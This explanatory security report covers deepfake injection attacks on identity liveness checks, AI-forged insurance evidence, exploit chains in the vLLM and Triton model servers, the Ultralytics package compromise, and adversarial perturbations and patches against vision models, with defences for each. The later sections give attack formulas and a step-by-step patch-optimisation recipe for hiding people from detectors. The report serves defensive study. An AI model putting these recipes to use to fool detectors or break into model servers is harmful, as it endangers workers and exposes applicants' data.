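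Group-IB dates the 8,065 attempts to January to August 2025, but it also places 1,618 of them in September to December 2024 and the other 80 per cent later. The figures are consistent only if the total covers all twelve months, which would leave about 6,450 attempts for January to August. Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud* describes the attempts as injection attacks on liveness checks. Group-IB writes of "deepfake photos" in its account of the case and lists virtual cameras among the tools used for such fraud. Injection is therefore likely, but not confirmed for every attempt.

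Group-IB introduced new detection rules at the institution in late November 2024, and says the number of new devices fell sharply afterwards. Attempts seem to have doubled over the same period, from about 400 a month to about 800. Both can be true if fraudsters kept using devices they already had, or if the new rules caught attempts that had gone unnoticed.

Lim (2025), in *Finance companies fight back against AI deepfakes*, reports that over 70 per cent of new enrolment attempts at some firms were fake. This share is more useful than a growth rate, but these firms may be among the worst affected.

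Most of the percentages in circulation are growth rates, and most come from companies that sell detection products. They rarely come with the number of attacks or the number of checks behind them:

- The Paypers' *iProov's 2026 Threat Intelligence Report flags surge in AI-driven identity attacks* gives a 741 per cent rise in injection attacks on iOS devices in 2025. The rise was 14 per cent in the first half of the year and 1,151 per cent in the second.
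- Entrust's *Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise* (2025) puts the annual growth of injection attacks at 40 per cent.
- BetaNews' *Deepfake fraud attempts grow over 2,000 percent* takes its figure of 2,137 per cent over three years from Signicat, which based its data on responses from 1,200 people in finance and payments.
- ASIS International passes on a forecast that document deepfakes will grow by 3,892 per cent in 2026, from 11.9 per cent of deepfake fraud in 2025.

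A rise of 741 per cent could mean that 8 attacks became 67, or that 8,000 became 67,000. A company also finds more attacks when it gains customers or improves its detector. Carta and the World Economic Forum both quote iProov's earlier figure of 783 per cent for 2024, but this adds no evidence because the figure still comes from one company. A business deciding how much to spend would learn more by counting confirmed injection attempts per 10,000 applications in its own records.

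### Damage photos, receipts and certificates

Claims fraud usually needs no injection, because most insurers and shops let customers upload a stored file, which they can edit first. Dutch investigators quoted in Standart's *Измамите с изкуствен интелект създават все повече проблеми* say that such forgery is old but used to be harder. One remembers people spending a whole day in Photoshop on a document that they would now give to a chatbot.

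Small claims make good targets because insurers often pay them quickly. Habertürk's *Yapay zeka ile sigorta dolandırıcılığı* describes fraudsters in Turkey who photograph their own undamaged cars and add broken glass with AI. FraudFlow, which sells fraud detection to insurers, told the newspaper that it had found 39 suspect files worth about 6.5 million lira in total. In a Dutch case, a customer claimed €1,200 for a Louis Vuitton bag she said her dog had chewed, but an employee noticed that AI had altered the photo.

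Two American cases have reached the authorities, though neither account reports a conviction. The North Carolina Department of Insurance's *Guilford County woman faces insurance fraud, related charges for using AI* lists five counts of insurance fraud and five of attempting to obtain property by false pretence. Investigators accuse the woman of using an AI application to add severe damage to pictures of her belongings, and of taking other pictures from the internet. She allegedly filed the claims within eleven days in November 2025 and sought a total of $4,876.

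Tampa Bay 28's *Pinellas Park woman arrested for using AI to make fake insurance claim* reports that a motorcycle in Florida crashed in February while uninsured, and that its owner used an AI program and fake photos to file a claim in April. The insurer, Progressive, obtained police records that dated the crash to February, which led to the discovery of the fake claim. Those records would have contradicted the claim no matter how convincing the photos were.

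Jung reports in *Man who used AI to fake 900 million won balance* that a man facing arrest for fraud in South Korea submitted an AI-forged bank certificate through his lawyer. It showed more than 900 million won in an account that held 23 won. The judge accepted that he could repay his victims and refused the warrant, though a call to the bank would have exposed the forgery. Prosecutors later discovered it, and the man was sentenced to seven years in prison for fraud and forgery.

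Online marketplaces also settle disputes from photos. SAS's *Insurers grapple with new fraud threat* (2026), a press release from a company that sells fraud detection, mentions a host at a large short-term rental company who used manipulated pictures to accuse a guest of causing thousands of dollars in damage. It also describes an insurer that asked for help with a surge in fake receipt images. A retailer takes the same risk when it refunds a damaged item without asking for it back, since the photo may be its only evidence. The insurance cases don't show how often retailers receive fake photos.

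The totals British insurers have published mostly count fraud in general. Aviva (2026) found more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025, and Admiral detected £86.8 million in fraudulent claims that year, but neither total measures image forgery. Aviva says that fraudsters increasingly use AI-generated images and documents, and Admiral's fraud teams have seen AI-altered pictures of damaged watches.

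TechRadar's *Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud* reports that Zurich's UK business and the software company Quantexa found AI-fabricated evidence in about one in five fake claims. If that share applies to all 4,359 fraudulent claims Zurich uncovered in a year, roughly 870 involved such evidence. These figures cover only fraud that Zurich caught, and good forgeries are the least likely to be caught. Large Dutch insurers either declined to give numbers or had none, although their trade association is certain that cases are increasing.

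Customers' attitudes suggest that many forgeries will be small. Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study*, a survey by a company that supplies insurers with data and software, found that 55 per cent of Generation Z consumers said they were at least somewhat likely to make a minor, rule-bending edit to a claim photo or document, compared with 12 per cent of baby boomers. What people say they might do is weak evidence of what they have done, but a customer who exaggerates real damage is harder to catch than one who claims for a crash that never happened.

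### Device checks and laboratory tests

The account service can inspect the phone as well as the picture. Its app can check for rooting, software that intercepts camera requests, and new or duplicate cameras. It can also check whether the camera changes during the session and whether the applicant's movements follow each prompt after a plausible delay. The World Economic Forum recommends verifying applicants in an app with built-in integrity checks rather than in a browser, where the service can inspect less.

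These checks run on the fraudster's own device, so he can try to change their results. They also produce false alarms, because some honest people root their phones or use streaming software for work. None of them stops a presentation attack, in which the phone and the camera are genuine.

Independent laboratories test defences against presentation attacks and injection attacks under separate standards. ID Tech's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks* calls ISO/IEC 30107-3 the long-standing benchmark for presentation-attack detection. A supplier can hold a good result under that standard and still have no tested defence against virtual cameras. Injection attacks had no equivalent standard until November 2024, when CEN, the European standards body, published CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection*. It is a provisional specification, initially valid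 for three years.

Under CEN/TS 18099, the laboratory first looks for an attack that gets through and then tries to reproduce it. It rates each attack's difficulty as basic, substantial or high. The ratings reflect factors such as the time and expertise an attack requires, according to the test laboratory iBeta in a sponsored Biometric Update article, *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). iBeta's substantial level covers virtual webcams and emulators. At the high level, testers alter the phone's operating system so that the camera service delivers false video.

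A pass therefore means that skilled people failed to find a repeatable attack at a stated level in the time they had. Carta himself notes that no system is free of vulnerabilities. iBeta also counts a defence as successful if any part of the system stops the attack, so a buyer who installs only one component can't rely on the result. The buyer should ask for the level, the date, the software version and the platforms tested. The buyer should also ask for the BPCER, because a product could pass by refusing nearly everyone.

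ISO is developing an international successor, *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection* (ISO/IEC 25456). It was still a working draft in mid-2026, and iBeta expects publication in 2027. The draft includes tests with genuine users but does not cover presentation attacks, which remain under the older standard, so suppliers will still need both. In Europe, the identity-proofing standard ETSI 119 461 already requires evidence of injection testing, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. ISO has also approved a project on deepfake detectors, *Information technology — Biometric deepfake attack detection — Testing and reporting*, which should eventually make suppliers' accuracy claims easier to compare.

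### Forensic detectors

A forensic detector checks an image for traces of editing or synthesis. In face-swapped video, these include flicker, visible joins at the edge of the face, shadows that don't match the room, and lips or eyelids that move slightly late. Compression often makes these traces more obvious, so the World Economic Forum advises suppliers to examine the video the service receives instead of the preview on the phone. In documents, Dutch investigators look for a mismatched font, a broken line or an invoice unlike others from the same shop. They also check whether a photo is a screenshot and ask for the original or several more pictures, because AI edits often differ from one picture to the next.

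Developers train detectors on the forgeries they know about, so accuracy can drop when a new image generator appears. A fraudster with access to the same detector can also keep editing an image until the detector no longer flags it. Honest customers' photos can be hard to classify too, because phones sharpen and blend photos automatically, and messaging apps compress them and often remove the data that describes how they were taken.

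An insurer can deny a genuine claim if a detector wrongly flags its images as AI-generated. The director of investigation at a British loss adjuster raises this concern in O'Hanlon's (2026) *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*. Verisk's *AI editing tools are fueling a new era of insurance fraud* found that 36 per cent of consumers worry about delays or refusals after a mistaken flag. A detector's score works better as a reason to ask for more evidence than as proof of fraud. Similarly, the Finnish insurer Pop Vakuutus assesses each claim as a whole, and a single picture or document doesn't normally decide it, according to Dagens PS's *Branschen varnar*.

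### Signed photographs and identity documents

Another approach is to record a picture's origin when it is taken. The camera or app uses a secret key to calculate a digital signature from the file, and the recipient uses the matching public key to check that the file has not changed since. Content Credentials, based on an open technical standard, extend this to a signed record that can accompany the picture and list the device or program that made it and any later edits.

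The signature verifies the file's history but doesn't show that the scene was real. If someone uses a signing camera to photograph a good print of a dented car, the new photo gets a valid signature. Many genuine photos have no credentials, and others lose them when someone takes a screenshot or sends the picture through an app that strips them, so an insurer can't treat missing credentials as evidence of fraud. Hardware support is also unlikely to become universal soon. Experts at the European Association for Biometrics told Biometric Update that cameras could prove their identity cryptographically, but that a legal requirement is unlikely in the near future and many consumer cameras remain unprotected.

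Insurers can prevent some fraud by requiring customers to take photos inside the company's own app, which blocks the easiest method, uploading an edited file. An injection tool can still supply a claims app with false video, just as it can an identity check, so Standart's report that in-app capture keeps out edited pictures is too optimistic. Insurers that use in-app capture therefore need the same device checks as the account service.

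A business can verify identity documents without relying on photographs of them. Modern passports contain a chip with the holder's details and portrait, signed by the issuing state. A phone can read the chip by radio, and the service can verify the signature. If a forger changes the stored portrait or even one letter of the name, verification fails, however convincing the printed page looks. Digital driving licences and identity wallets on phones also rely on signatures. Checking these signatures prevents the last attack in the table, in which the fraudster puts his own face on somebody else's document. But this excludes applicants who have no chipped document or no phone that can read one, so most services will keep a photo route open, and fraudsters will choose that route if its checks are weaker.

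A valid signature also doesn't show who is holding the document. A thief can present the genuine chip in a stolen passport, so the service still has to compare the signed portrait with a live face. That comparison again relies on a liveness test, which an attacker can try to fool with a virtual camera. The issuer can have the same weakness. Carta warns that injection attacks are a major threat when citizens enrol for the European digital identity wallet. An impostor who gets through enrolment receives a correctly signed credential in someone else's name, and every business that checks the signature will find it valid.

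## Flaws in the software that decodes images and runs models

A malicious image file attacks the software that opens it, so it doesn't have to look convincing to the account service's models or staff, as a forged passport photo does. An attacker who succeeds can take over the server before the AI model receives any image data.

### Why opening an image is risky

An image decoder reserves memory for the pixels based on dimensions that the sender wrote into the file. Most of the common decoders are written in C or C++, which don't automatically check whether data fits the space reserved for it.

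If the decoder doesn't check either, the surplus data overwrites whatever comes next in memory. This error is called a buffer overflow, or a heap overflow if it happens in the heap, where a program keeps data whose size it learns only while running. Many overflows just crash the program. But the neighbouring memory may hold the address of code the program will run later, and an attacker who replaces that address can make the program run commands of their choice. On the account service, those commands could do anything the decoding program has permission to do, such as read other applicants' passport photos.

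Operating systems make this harder by placing a program's code and data at random addresses each time it starts, a defence called address space layout randomisation (ASLR). The attacker can still overwrite an address but doesn't know what to replace it with, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program.

Supporting many image formats adds to the risk. Applicants' phones produce two or three kinds of image file, but a general-purpose decoding library can open dozens, and an attacker can send any of them. The dock is less exposed because its video comes from a single camera. An attacker would first have to take over that camera or get onto its network.

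### How two faults exposed vLLM servers

vLLM is a free program that runs language models and vision-language models on a server and answers requests from other software. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* puts its downloads at more than three million a month. In February 2026 a flaw became public that lets an outsider run commands on the server by sending it a link to a malicious video. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778*, named after the flaw's number in the public catalogue, gives it a severity of 9.8 out of 10. The attacker needs neither a login nor any action by a user.

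NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes an attack chain that starts with an error message. When vLLM received an invalid image, the imaging library PIL raised an error, and vLLM returned the error text to the client. The text included a heap address, which revealed roughly where the program's data sat in memory and cut the number of guesses needed to get past ASLR from four billion to about eight.

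The chain's other fault was in a decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format that can also store video frames. vLLM passes videos to OpenCV, a vision library that includes its own copy of the video software FFmpeg, which decodes them. A JPEG 2000 file can include a record that assigns the colour channels. The decoder applied this record even when it assigned a large channel to the space reserved for a smaller one, which caused a heap overflow.

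OSV's *vLLM has RCE In Video Processing* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, adds that a default installation had no authentication. Operators who had set an API key were still exposed, because one route into the server didn't require the key. The flaw affects only servers that run a video model on vLLM versions from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1.

Suppose the account service uses such a model to assess selfie videos. An applicant can't normally contact the model server directly, but he might still reach the decoder if the website passes on his video. He also learns the address only if the website shows him the server's error message.

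Neither fault looks as serious alone. A leaked address does not by itself give an attacker control over the server. *CVE-2025-9951* (2025), from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, scores the FFmpeg flaw 7.2, but on a newer version of the severity scale, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. CISA's assessments show the difference more directly. It judged that attackers could not readily automate an attack on the FFmpeg flaw, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2025-9951 (GCVE-0-2025-9951)* (2025), but could automate the vLLM chain, according to MITRE's *vLLM leaks a heap address when PIL throws an error* (2026). A team that ranks repairs by score alone might delay fixing the video library and never fix the error message.

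The FFmpeg flaw had been public since 9 September 2025, almost five months before the vLLM disclosure. Updating the operating system's FFmpeg doesn't fix the problem because OpenCV uses its own copy. Operating systems were also slow to patch their copies. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) listed a fix for release 24.04 but none for 22.04, because the change would have been too intrusive, and Debian's *CVE-2025-9951* listed three releases as vulnerable.

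Red Hat offered no workaround because none met its standards for ease of use and stability, so its customers had to update. Red Hat includes vLLM in several products, and MITRE's record lists eight Red Hat advisories for them. A business that buys vLLM inside another product depends on that product's supplier for the fix and may not know that it runs vLLM.

### The Triton server and its shared memory

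NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server runs many kinds of models, including object detectors. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the cloud security firm Wiz, describes a chain of flaws in the server that also begins with an error message. Triton runs some models through a component called the Python backend, which uses shared memory, an area that several programs on one machine can access, to exchange data with the process that runs the model. The area's name is meant to stay private, but Wiz found that an oversized request could produce an error message containing the full name.

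Triton also lets clients use shared memory to avoid sending large inputs over the network. The client names a memory area, and Triton reads the input and writes the output there. Triton didn't check whether the area belonged to the client, so an attacker could supply the leaked name and use ordinary requests to read and change the backend's private memory.

Wiz says an attacker could then take full control of the server, though it withheld the details. The attacker could steal the models, read the data they process and change their outputs. If the dock's detector ran on Triton, the attacker could copy it, watch the floor or remove every "person" box before the result reached the conveyor's controller. Businesses that never chose the Python backend may still be using it, because several other backends depend on it.

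Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* describes two flaws that an engineer at the security firm found in their first month. Triton reserved memory based on how many pieces a web request arrived in, and the sender could influence that number. A request split into enough pieces crashed the server. The engineer then tried many variations but did not find a way to run commands. At least one of the bugs had been in Triton for over five years.

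Both of these flaws received a score of 9.8, although Trail of Bits demonstrated only a crash. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) gives a lower score, 8.1, to one of the flaws in Wiz's chain, which Wiz described as a route to taking over the server. The scores reflect what a flaw might allow and how hard it seems to exploit, so they are only a rough guide to what attackers can do.

NVIDIA fixed both sets of flaws in version 25.07, released on 4 August 2025, 81 days after Wiz reported its findings. That version is no longer sufficient, because AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists three more flaws that NVIDIA fixed in version 25.08. One flaw described in *Security Bulletin* (2025), a copy of NVIDIA's September notice, again involves an attacker finding and accessing the Python backend's shared memory.

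### The Ultralytics compromise

An attacker can also tamper with software before a business installs it. Ultralytics is a Python package for training and running YOLO, a popular family of object detectors. In December 2024, somebody published four malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

The project used GitHub Actions, a service that builds and publishes software automatically. According to *github actions security in python packages* (2026), one automated job with permission to write to the build cache, a store of files for later builds, ran code from an outsider's proposed change. The attacker used this to plant files in the cache. The legitimate publishing job later restored them and built a cryptocurrency miner into versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42. The attacker also stole a token for uploading packages and used it to publish 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 directly. The project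 had patched the weakness in August 2024 but accidentally reintroduced it ten days after the advisory.

Users noticed the compromise of the Ultralytics package before any automatic check did. Gooding (2024) reports in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* that one user found that the code on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub, and another saw processor use jump to 100 per cent. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) report in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* that the malicious versions were available for more than 12 hours.

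PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) says the attacker did not exploit a flaw in PyPI itself. Investigators could trace the attack through attestations, which are signed records of where and how a package was built. The attestations for the first two malicious versions correctly showed that they came from the project's own publishing job, so a business that checked only for a valid attestation would have accepted them. The last two versions had no attestations, so an installer that required attestations could have refused both.

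A malicious package can do worse damage than mining, because it runs with the permissions of the program that loads it. It could copy camera footage or change the detector's output. (Downloaded model files can carry malicious code too.)

Weak build systems remain a problem. Trail of Bits' *We hardened zizmor's GitHub Actions static analyzer* (2026) traces the compromise of Trivy, a security scanner, to a misconfigured automated job. The firm tested zizmor, a free tool that looks for such mistakes, on 41,253 real build configurations and fixed several faults in the tool.

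### Which flaws attackers have used

The Ultralytics compromise is the only confirmed attack among these cases. CISA recorded no exploitation of the vLLM flaw on 3 February 2026, the day after its disclosure. Orca Security found no public confirmation of exploitation, but warned that a detailed technical description was available. The flaw isn't in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, according to *vLLM 0.8.3*, a scanning company's page on the flaw.

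In September 2025, CISA noted a proof of concept for the FFmpeg flaw, meaning that someone had shown how to trigger it. As of 6 August 2025, CISA had recorded no exploitation of CVE-2025-23319, one of the flaws in Wiz's Triton chain. Trail of Bits crashed a test server but reported no attacks on real ones. Researchers demonstrated a different Triton flaw at the Pwn2Own hacking contest. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server LoadFromSharedMemory Out-Of-Bounds Read Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) says attackers could combine that flaw with others to run commands with the highest privileges.

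CISA made its assessments within days of each disclosure, so they are weak evidence about the months that followed. Owners may also not notice an intruder who steals a model or reads images.

Criminals attack AI servers through known flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* describes a campaign that researchers have tracked since April 2026. Most of the infected machines seemed to be running AI services such as LiteLLM, which passes requests to language models, and Ollama, which runs them. The attackers probably got into LiteLLM through a flaw for which a fix has been available since April. The report doesn't mention image decoders, but the powerful processors in vision servers are as useful for mining.

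### Containing the decoder

The most effective protection is to plan for somebody eventually breaking the decoder. The account service can open each upload in a separate process that has no network connection, no access to passwords or stored documents, and strict limits on memory and time. An attacker who takes over that process with a malicious file gains little unless they can also escape it. The service should discard the process after each file so that an intruder can't stay and read the next applicant's passport.

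Re-encoding works well with this arrangement. The isolated process decodes the upload and passes only plain pixels to another program, which writes them to a new file in one simple format. The main system then never opens the file the applicant sent. The isolated process still has to decode the original, so re-encoding doesn't make decoding safe. Re-encoding also removes signatures and can erase signs of editing, so the service should check Content Credentials inside the isolated process and keep the original for investigators. On the dock, re-encoding 30 frames a second may take too long, and isolating the decoder matters more.

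A list of allowed formats stops attackers from reaching rarely used decoders. The service must check each file's contents rather than its extension, since anyone can rename a file. For video it must also check the format of the frames, because the vLLM attack used an ordinary kind of video file that contained JPEG 2000 images. Operators can also install a version of the decoding library that leaves out every format they don't need.

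Size limits protect against files that expand enormously when opened. vLLM's *Security*, the project's guide for operators, lists default limits of 256 megabytes for a download and about 179 million pixels for an image. The pixel limit is nearly 15 times the size of a 12-megapixel phone photo, so the account service could set a much lower one. The software has to apply the limit before it reserves memory for the image.

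Limits also have to cover every way of sending data to the decoder. NixOS, a Linux distribution, lists a vLLM flaw in which the cap on video frames didn't apply to one way of submitting them, so a single request could contain thousands of frames and crash the server. The developers fixed this in version 0.19.0. Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, describes a later flaw that let outsiders exhaust the server's memory through the vision model Nemotron-VL.

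Generic error messages would have removed the first step of both the vLLM and Triton attack chains. The applicant needs to know only that the service couldn't read the image. The server can give him a reference number and write the details to an internal log. This takes almost no work, but it doesn't fix the overflow, and an attacker may find another way to learn an address.

### Protecting the model server

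Model servers are often built on the assumption that only trusted software can reach them. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* says that its Triton model server typically sits behind a gateway that controls access and passes on only validated requests. Trail of Bits found that authentication was off by default for most of Triton's functions. Roboflow's *Securing a Self-Hosted Server* describes a vision server that also requires no key unless the operator sets one, though by default, usually only programs on the same machine can reach it.

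vLLM's guide warns that its API key protects only some of the server's functions. Anyone who can reach the server without the key may still be able to run the model, pause it or, in some configurations, change its weights (the numbers that determine its answers). The guide recommends a reverse proxy, a separate program that receives all requests and forwards only those the operator has approved. A firewall should block all other connections to the model server, which should have no public internet address.

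A malicious file can still reach the model server by the normal route, because the account service's website has permission to use the server and forwards whatever an applicant uploads. The gateway checks the website's credentials but not the applicant's file, so the isolated decoder is necessary even behind a well-configured gateway.

Image links need separate rules because the server fetches the file itself. OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* describes how an attacker can give vLLM a link to an internal service that the attacker couldn't contact directly. vLLM lets operators restrict downloads to named domains and refuse redirects to others. OpenVINO's model server has a safer default, described in its *Security Considerations*, of blocking all image links until the operator allows specific domains. If the business doesn't need links, it should accept only uploaded files and block the model server's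 outgoing connections.

NVIDIA also advises running Triton as an ordinary user instead of an administrator. An intruder in the server process could still read the images it handles, but would find it harder to take over the rest of the machine. Triton can execute code stored alongside its models, so only a few trusted people should be able to change that storage.

### Pinned packages and patch deadlines

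PyPI advises developers to pin dependencies by specifying an exact version of each package and a checksum, a short fingerprint of the file. The installer rejects any file that doesn't match. A business that had pinned an earlier version of Ultralytics wouldn't have installed the malicious versions automatically. Waiting several days before adopting routine releases would also have avoided them, since they were available only for hours.

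A package's signature is evidence of where it came from, but the Ultralytics attestations show that a genuine build system can produce a malicious package. For important packages, a business can compare the published code with the project's source, as the user who noticed the difference did. It can also test new versions on a machine with no access to customer data and watch for unexpected connections or processor use.

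Pinning keeps out new malware but also preserves old flaws, so someone has to review the pinned versions regularly, using a complete list of what each package contains. A list that named only vLLM and OpenCV would not have revealed the vulnerable copy of FFmpeg.

The business should therefore set patch deadlines in advance and base them on exposure as well as severity. A few days is reasonable for a server that opens strangers' files when a flaw lets an attacker run commands without logging in. An internal server that handles only the company's own images can wait longer. If the supplier has no fix by the deadline, the business can turn off the affected function, such as video input in the vLLM case, and send applications to employees until an update arrives.

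## Patterns and pixel changes that mislead vision models

Vision models can give wrong answers even when every program in the pipeline works as its developers intended. The image file is valid and the decoder opens it correctly, but an attacker has designed part of the picture to push the model's score across a threshold. A software update can't fix this the way it can fix a decoder bug, because the weakness is in how the model turns pixels into scores.

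An adversarial perturbation is a small, calculated change to pixels that makes a model give a wrong output. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, define the altered image as one that changes the model's answer but not a person's, and that differs from the original by less than a set limit. An adversarial patch is a printable pattern that works through the camera and covers only one area of the image, which the attacker can alter without limit. Someone who uploads a file to the account service can use a perturbation because they control every pixel, while a thief at the dock needs a patch because he controls only what is in front of the camera.

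### How tiny changes add up

Many image models take a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the model receives 150,528 numbers. Suppose a very simple model multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and reports that the picture shows a person if the total is above zero. Some weights are 0.001 and the rest are -0.001. The pixel values run from 0 to 1, and an attacker may change each by up to 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, which most people would hardly notice.

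To hide a person, the attacker lowers every number with a positive weight and raises every number with a negative weight. Each change lowers the total by only 0.001 × 8/255, or about 0.00003, but together they lower it by about 4.7. A picture that scored 2, and so counted as showing a person, now scores −2.7.

Random noise of the same strength has far less effect. If the attacker raised or lowered each number by 8/255 at random, most of the changes would cancel out. What remains grows with the square root of the number of inputs. That square root is about 388 here, so the total typically moves by about 0.012. The calculated change moves it nearly 400 times as far. A vendor that demonstrates its model on grainy footage has therefore shown little about how well the model withstands an attack.

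### Finding the right direction

A neural network has no single weight for each input, but an attacker who has the model's internals can calculate its gradient, which gives one number per input: the rate at which the model's error grows as that input rises. For very small changes to the inputs, the network behaves much like the simple model above, with the gradient in place of the weights.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every input by the same amount, in whichever direction increases the error:

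x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the original image and y is its correct label. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and ∇ₓL is its gradient. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each entry, and ε is the size of the change. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer lowers the loss for that answer instead.

In *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026) tested FGSM on 500 images that three common models had all classified correctly. Changing each input by little more than one brightness step made each model misclassify at least 97.6 per cent of the images.

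FGSM is still a fairly weak attack. The gradient is accurate only close to the original picture, so one large step may go in a direction that stops helping halfway. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))]

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Π pulls back any input that has moved more than ε from its original value. Ten steps take about ten times as much computation as one, but this doesn't stop an attacker who prepares the image beforehand.

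These perturbations depend on exact pixel values, which compression and resizing change. An attacker who knows how the account service processes uploads can allow for those steps when calculating the perturbation. At the dock, an attacker would have to take over the camera or its video stream to set pixel values.

### Patterns that work through a camera

A printed pattern has to work at many sizes and angles and under different lighting. The attacker therefore optimises it for a whole collection of situations:

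1. He pastes a starting pattern onto people in many photographs, and varies its position, size, angle and brightness.
2. He runs a detector on the photographs and records the "person" scores.
3. He calculates how each pixel of the pattern affects the average score.
4. He adjusts the pattern slightly to lower that average, and repeats the process many times.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, express this as a search for the pattern p that minimises

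average over x and t of S(A(x, p, t)) + λ · V(p)

The function A places the pattern on photograph x with a random transformation t. S is typically the detector's confidence that it has found the object. V penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which cameras and printers tend to blur. λ sets how much that penalty counts. Researchers call the averaging "expectation over transformation". Many also add a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

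A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, and an appearing attack makes it report one that isn't there. At the dock, a jacket that hides its wearer from the detector endangers him as well as the goods, because the belt won't stop for him. A poster that the detector reports as a person stops the belt for no reason. If an attacker causes enough of these stops, a worker may tilt the camera away, which would disable the safety function.

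Lowering the confidence score isn't always enough to hide someone, because clustering may still recover a usable box from the detector's many candidates. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, therefore designed a patch that also pushes the boxes away from the person and disrupts the clustering. (Other patterns interfere with the same step to slow the system down.)

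### Distance, angle and what counts as success

Patches work less well at a distance because they fill fewer pixels. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches with a phone at up to nine metres, from different angles and in different light. They measured average precision (AP), a score out of 100 that combines the share of people a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. AP rose from about 60 at close range to 85 at nine metres. Brighter light also weakened the attacks. Distance gives some protection to a camera high above a dock, but little to one at head height beside a door.

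Viewing angle also matters, and common tests handle it poorly. Researchers often paste a patch onto a photograph and then rotate or stretch it, which leaves it flatter and more visible than a real sheet of paper seen from the side. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, built three-dimensional models of real scenes from photographs, placed patches in them and checked the results against real pictures in seven scenes. Their method matched the real pictures in 99.3 per cent of cases on whether the attack worked, compared with 93.5 per cent for flat images. The flat test's errors were concentrated in close, oblique views, where it could predict high success for patches that almost never worked. Many patches that worked in the view they were designed for failed outside a narrow range of distances and angles.

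AP can exaggerate an attack too. A patch may break one large box into several small ones, or shift the box so that it covers only a person's upper body. Either change lowers AP, even though the detector has still found the person. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count a person as hidden only if no box touches them. By this measure, their patch succeeded in up to 52 per cent of images on detectors it was not designed for. An image counts as a success if even one person in it is hidden, so crowded scenes raise the figure.

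Their measure suits the dock fairly well, since the belt stops if a small box around a worker's shoulders scores at least 0.5 and overlaps the danger zone. Cao and colleagues also found that patches designed on pictures about 600 pixels wide did poorly on pictures 1,200 or more pixels wide, in which people fill a smaller part of the frame.

### Attacks without the model's internals

An attacker who cannot obtain the target model can design a patch against a public detector and hope that it also works on the target. Researchers call this a transfer attack. It often works because developers train different models on similar pictures, so the models rely on similar features. Attackers can improve the odds by designing one patch against several detectors at once. The target's owner has no chance to notice the preparation because the attacker sends nothing to the target until the day of the attack.

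Transfer rates vary widely. In Mukta and colleagues' tests, perturbations made for one of two classifiers fooled the other every time. This result is surprising and needs repeating, because direct attacks on the same two models failed on a few images. Both models were also trained on the same public image collection, so a commercial product trained on private data should be harder to fool this way.

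Alternatively, an attacker can query the real system repeatedly. If it returns a score, the attacker makes small changes and keeps those that lower the score. Testing each of 150,528 inputs separately would take that many queries for a single step, so practical methods change many inputs at once, which gives a rougher estimate. If the system returns only "approved" or "refused", each answer provides much less information, so the attack takes more queries.

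Cao and colleagues note that query attacks usually take a lot of resources and easily raise alarms. The account service can make them harder still by withholding scores and limiting attempts per device and per document. It should also look for long series of nearly identical images. These measures don't hinder a transfer attack or someone who has copied the model from a stolen camera. At the dock, each query requires walking into the danger zone, so a thief would do better to find out which detector the site uses.

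### Published attacks on commercial cars

Traffic signs provide the best test of whether published attacks work on products. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from popular brands. They recreated three published attacks that aim to hide signs from detectors, using two public detectors to design the patterns, and put the patterns on STOP signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They drove each car towards the signs at 5 mph on a car park roof on sunny afternoons.

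Not every car recognised both signs, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute detector. The team ran each combination three times. The attack worked every time in two combinations and never in the other 28, an overall success rate of 6.67 per cent. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent for transfer to unfamiliar models.

Both successful attacks hid the STOP sign from the same car, so a low average success rate across products does not show that any particular product is safe. The results in the original papers were little help in predicting which attacks would work. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8 per cent, failed in every test, while one of the two that succeeded had a rate of 18.9 per cent.

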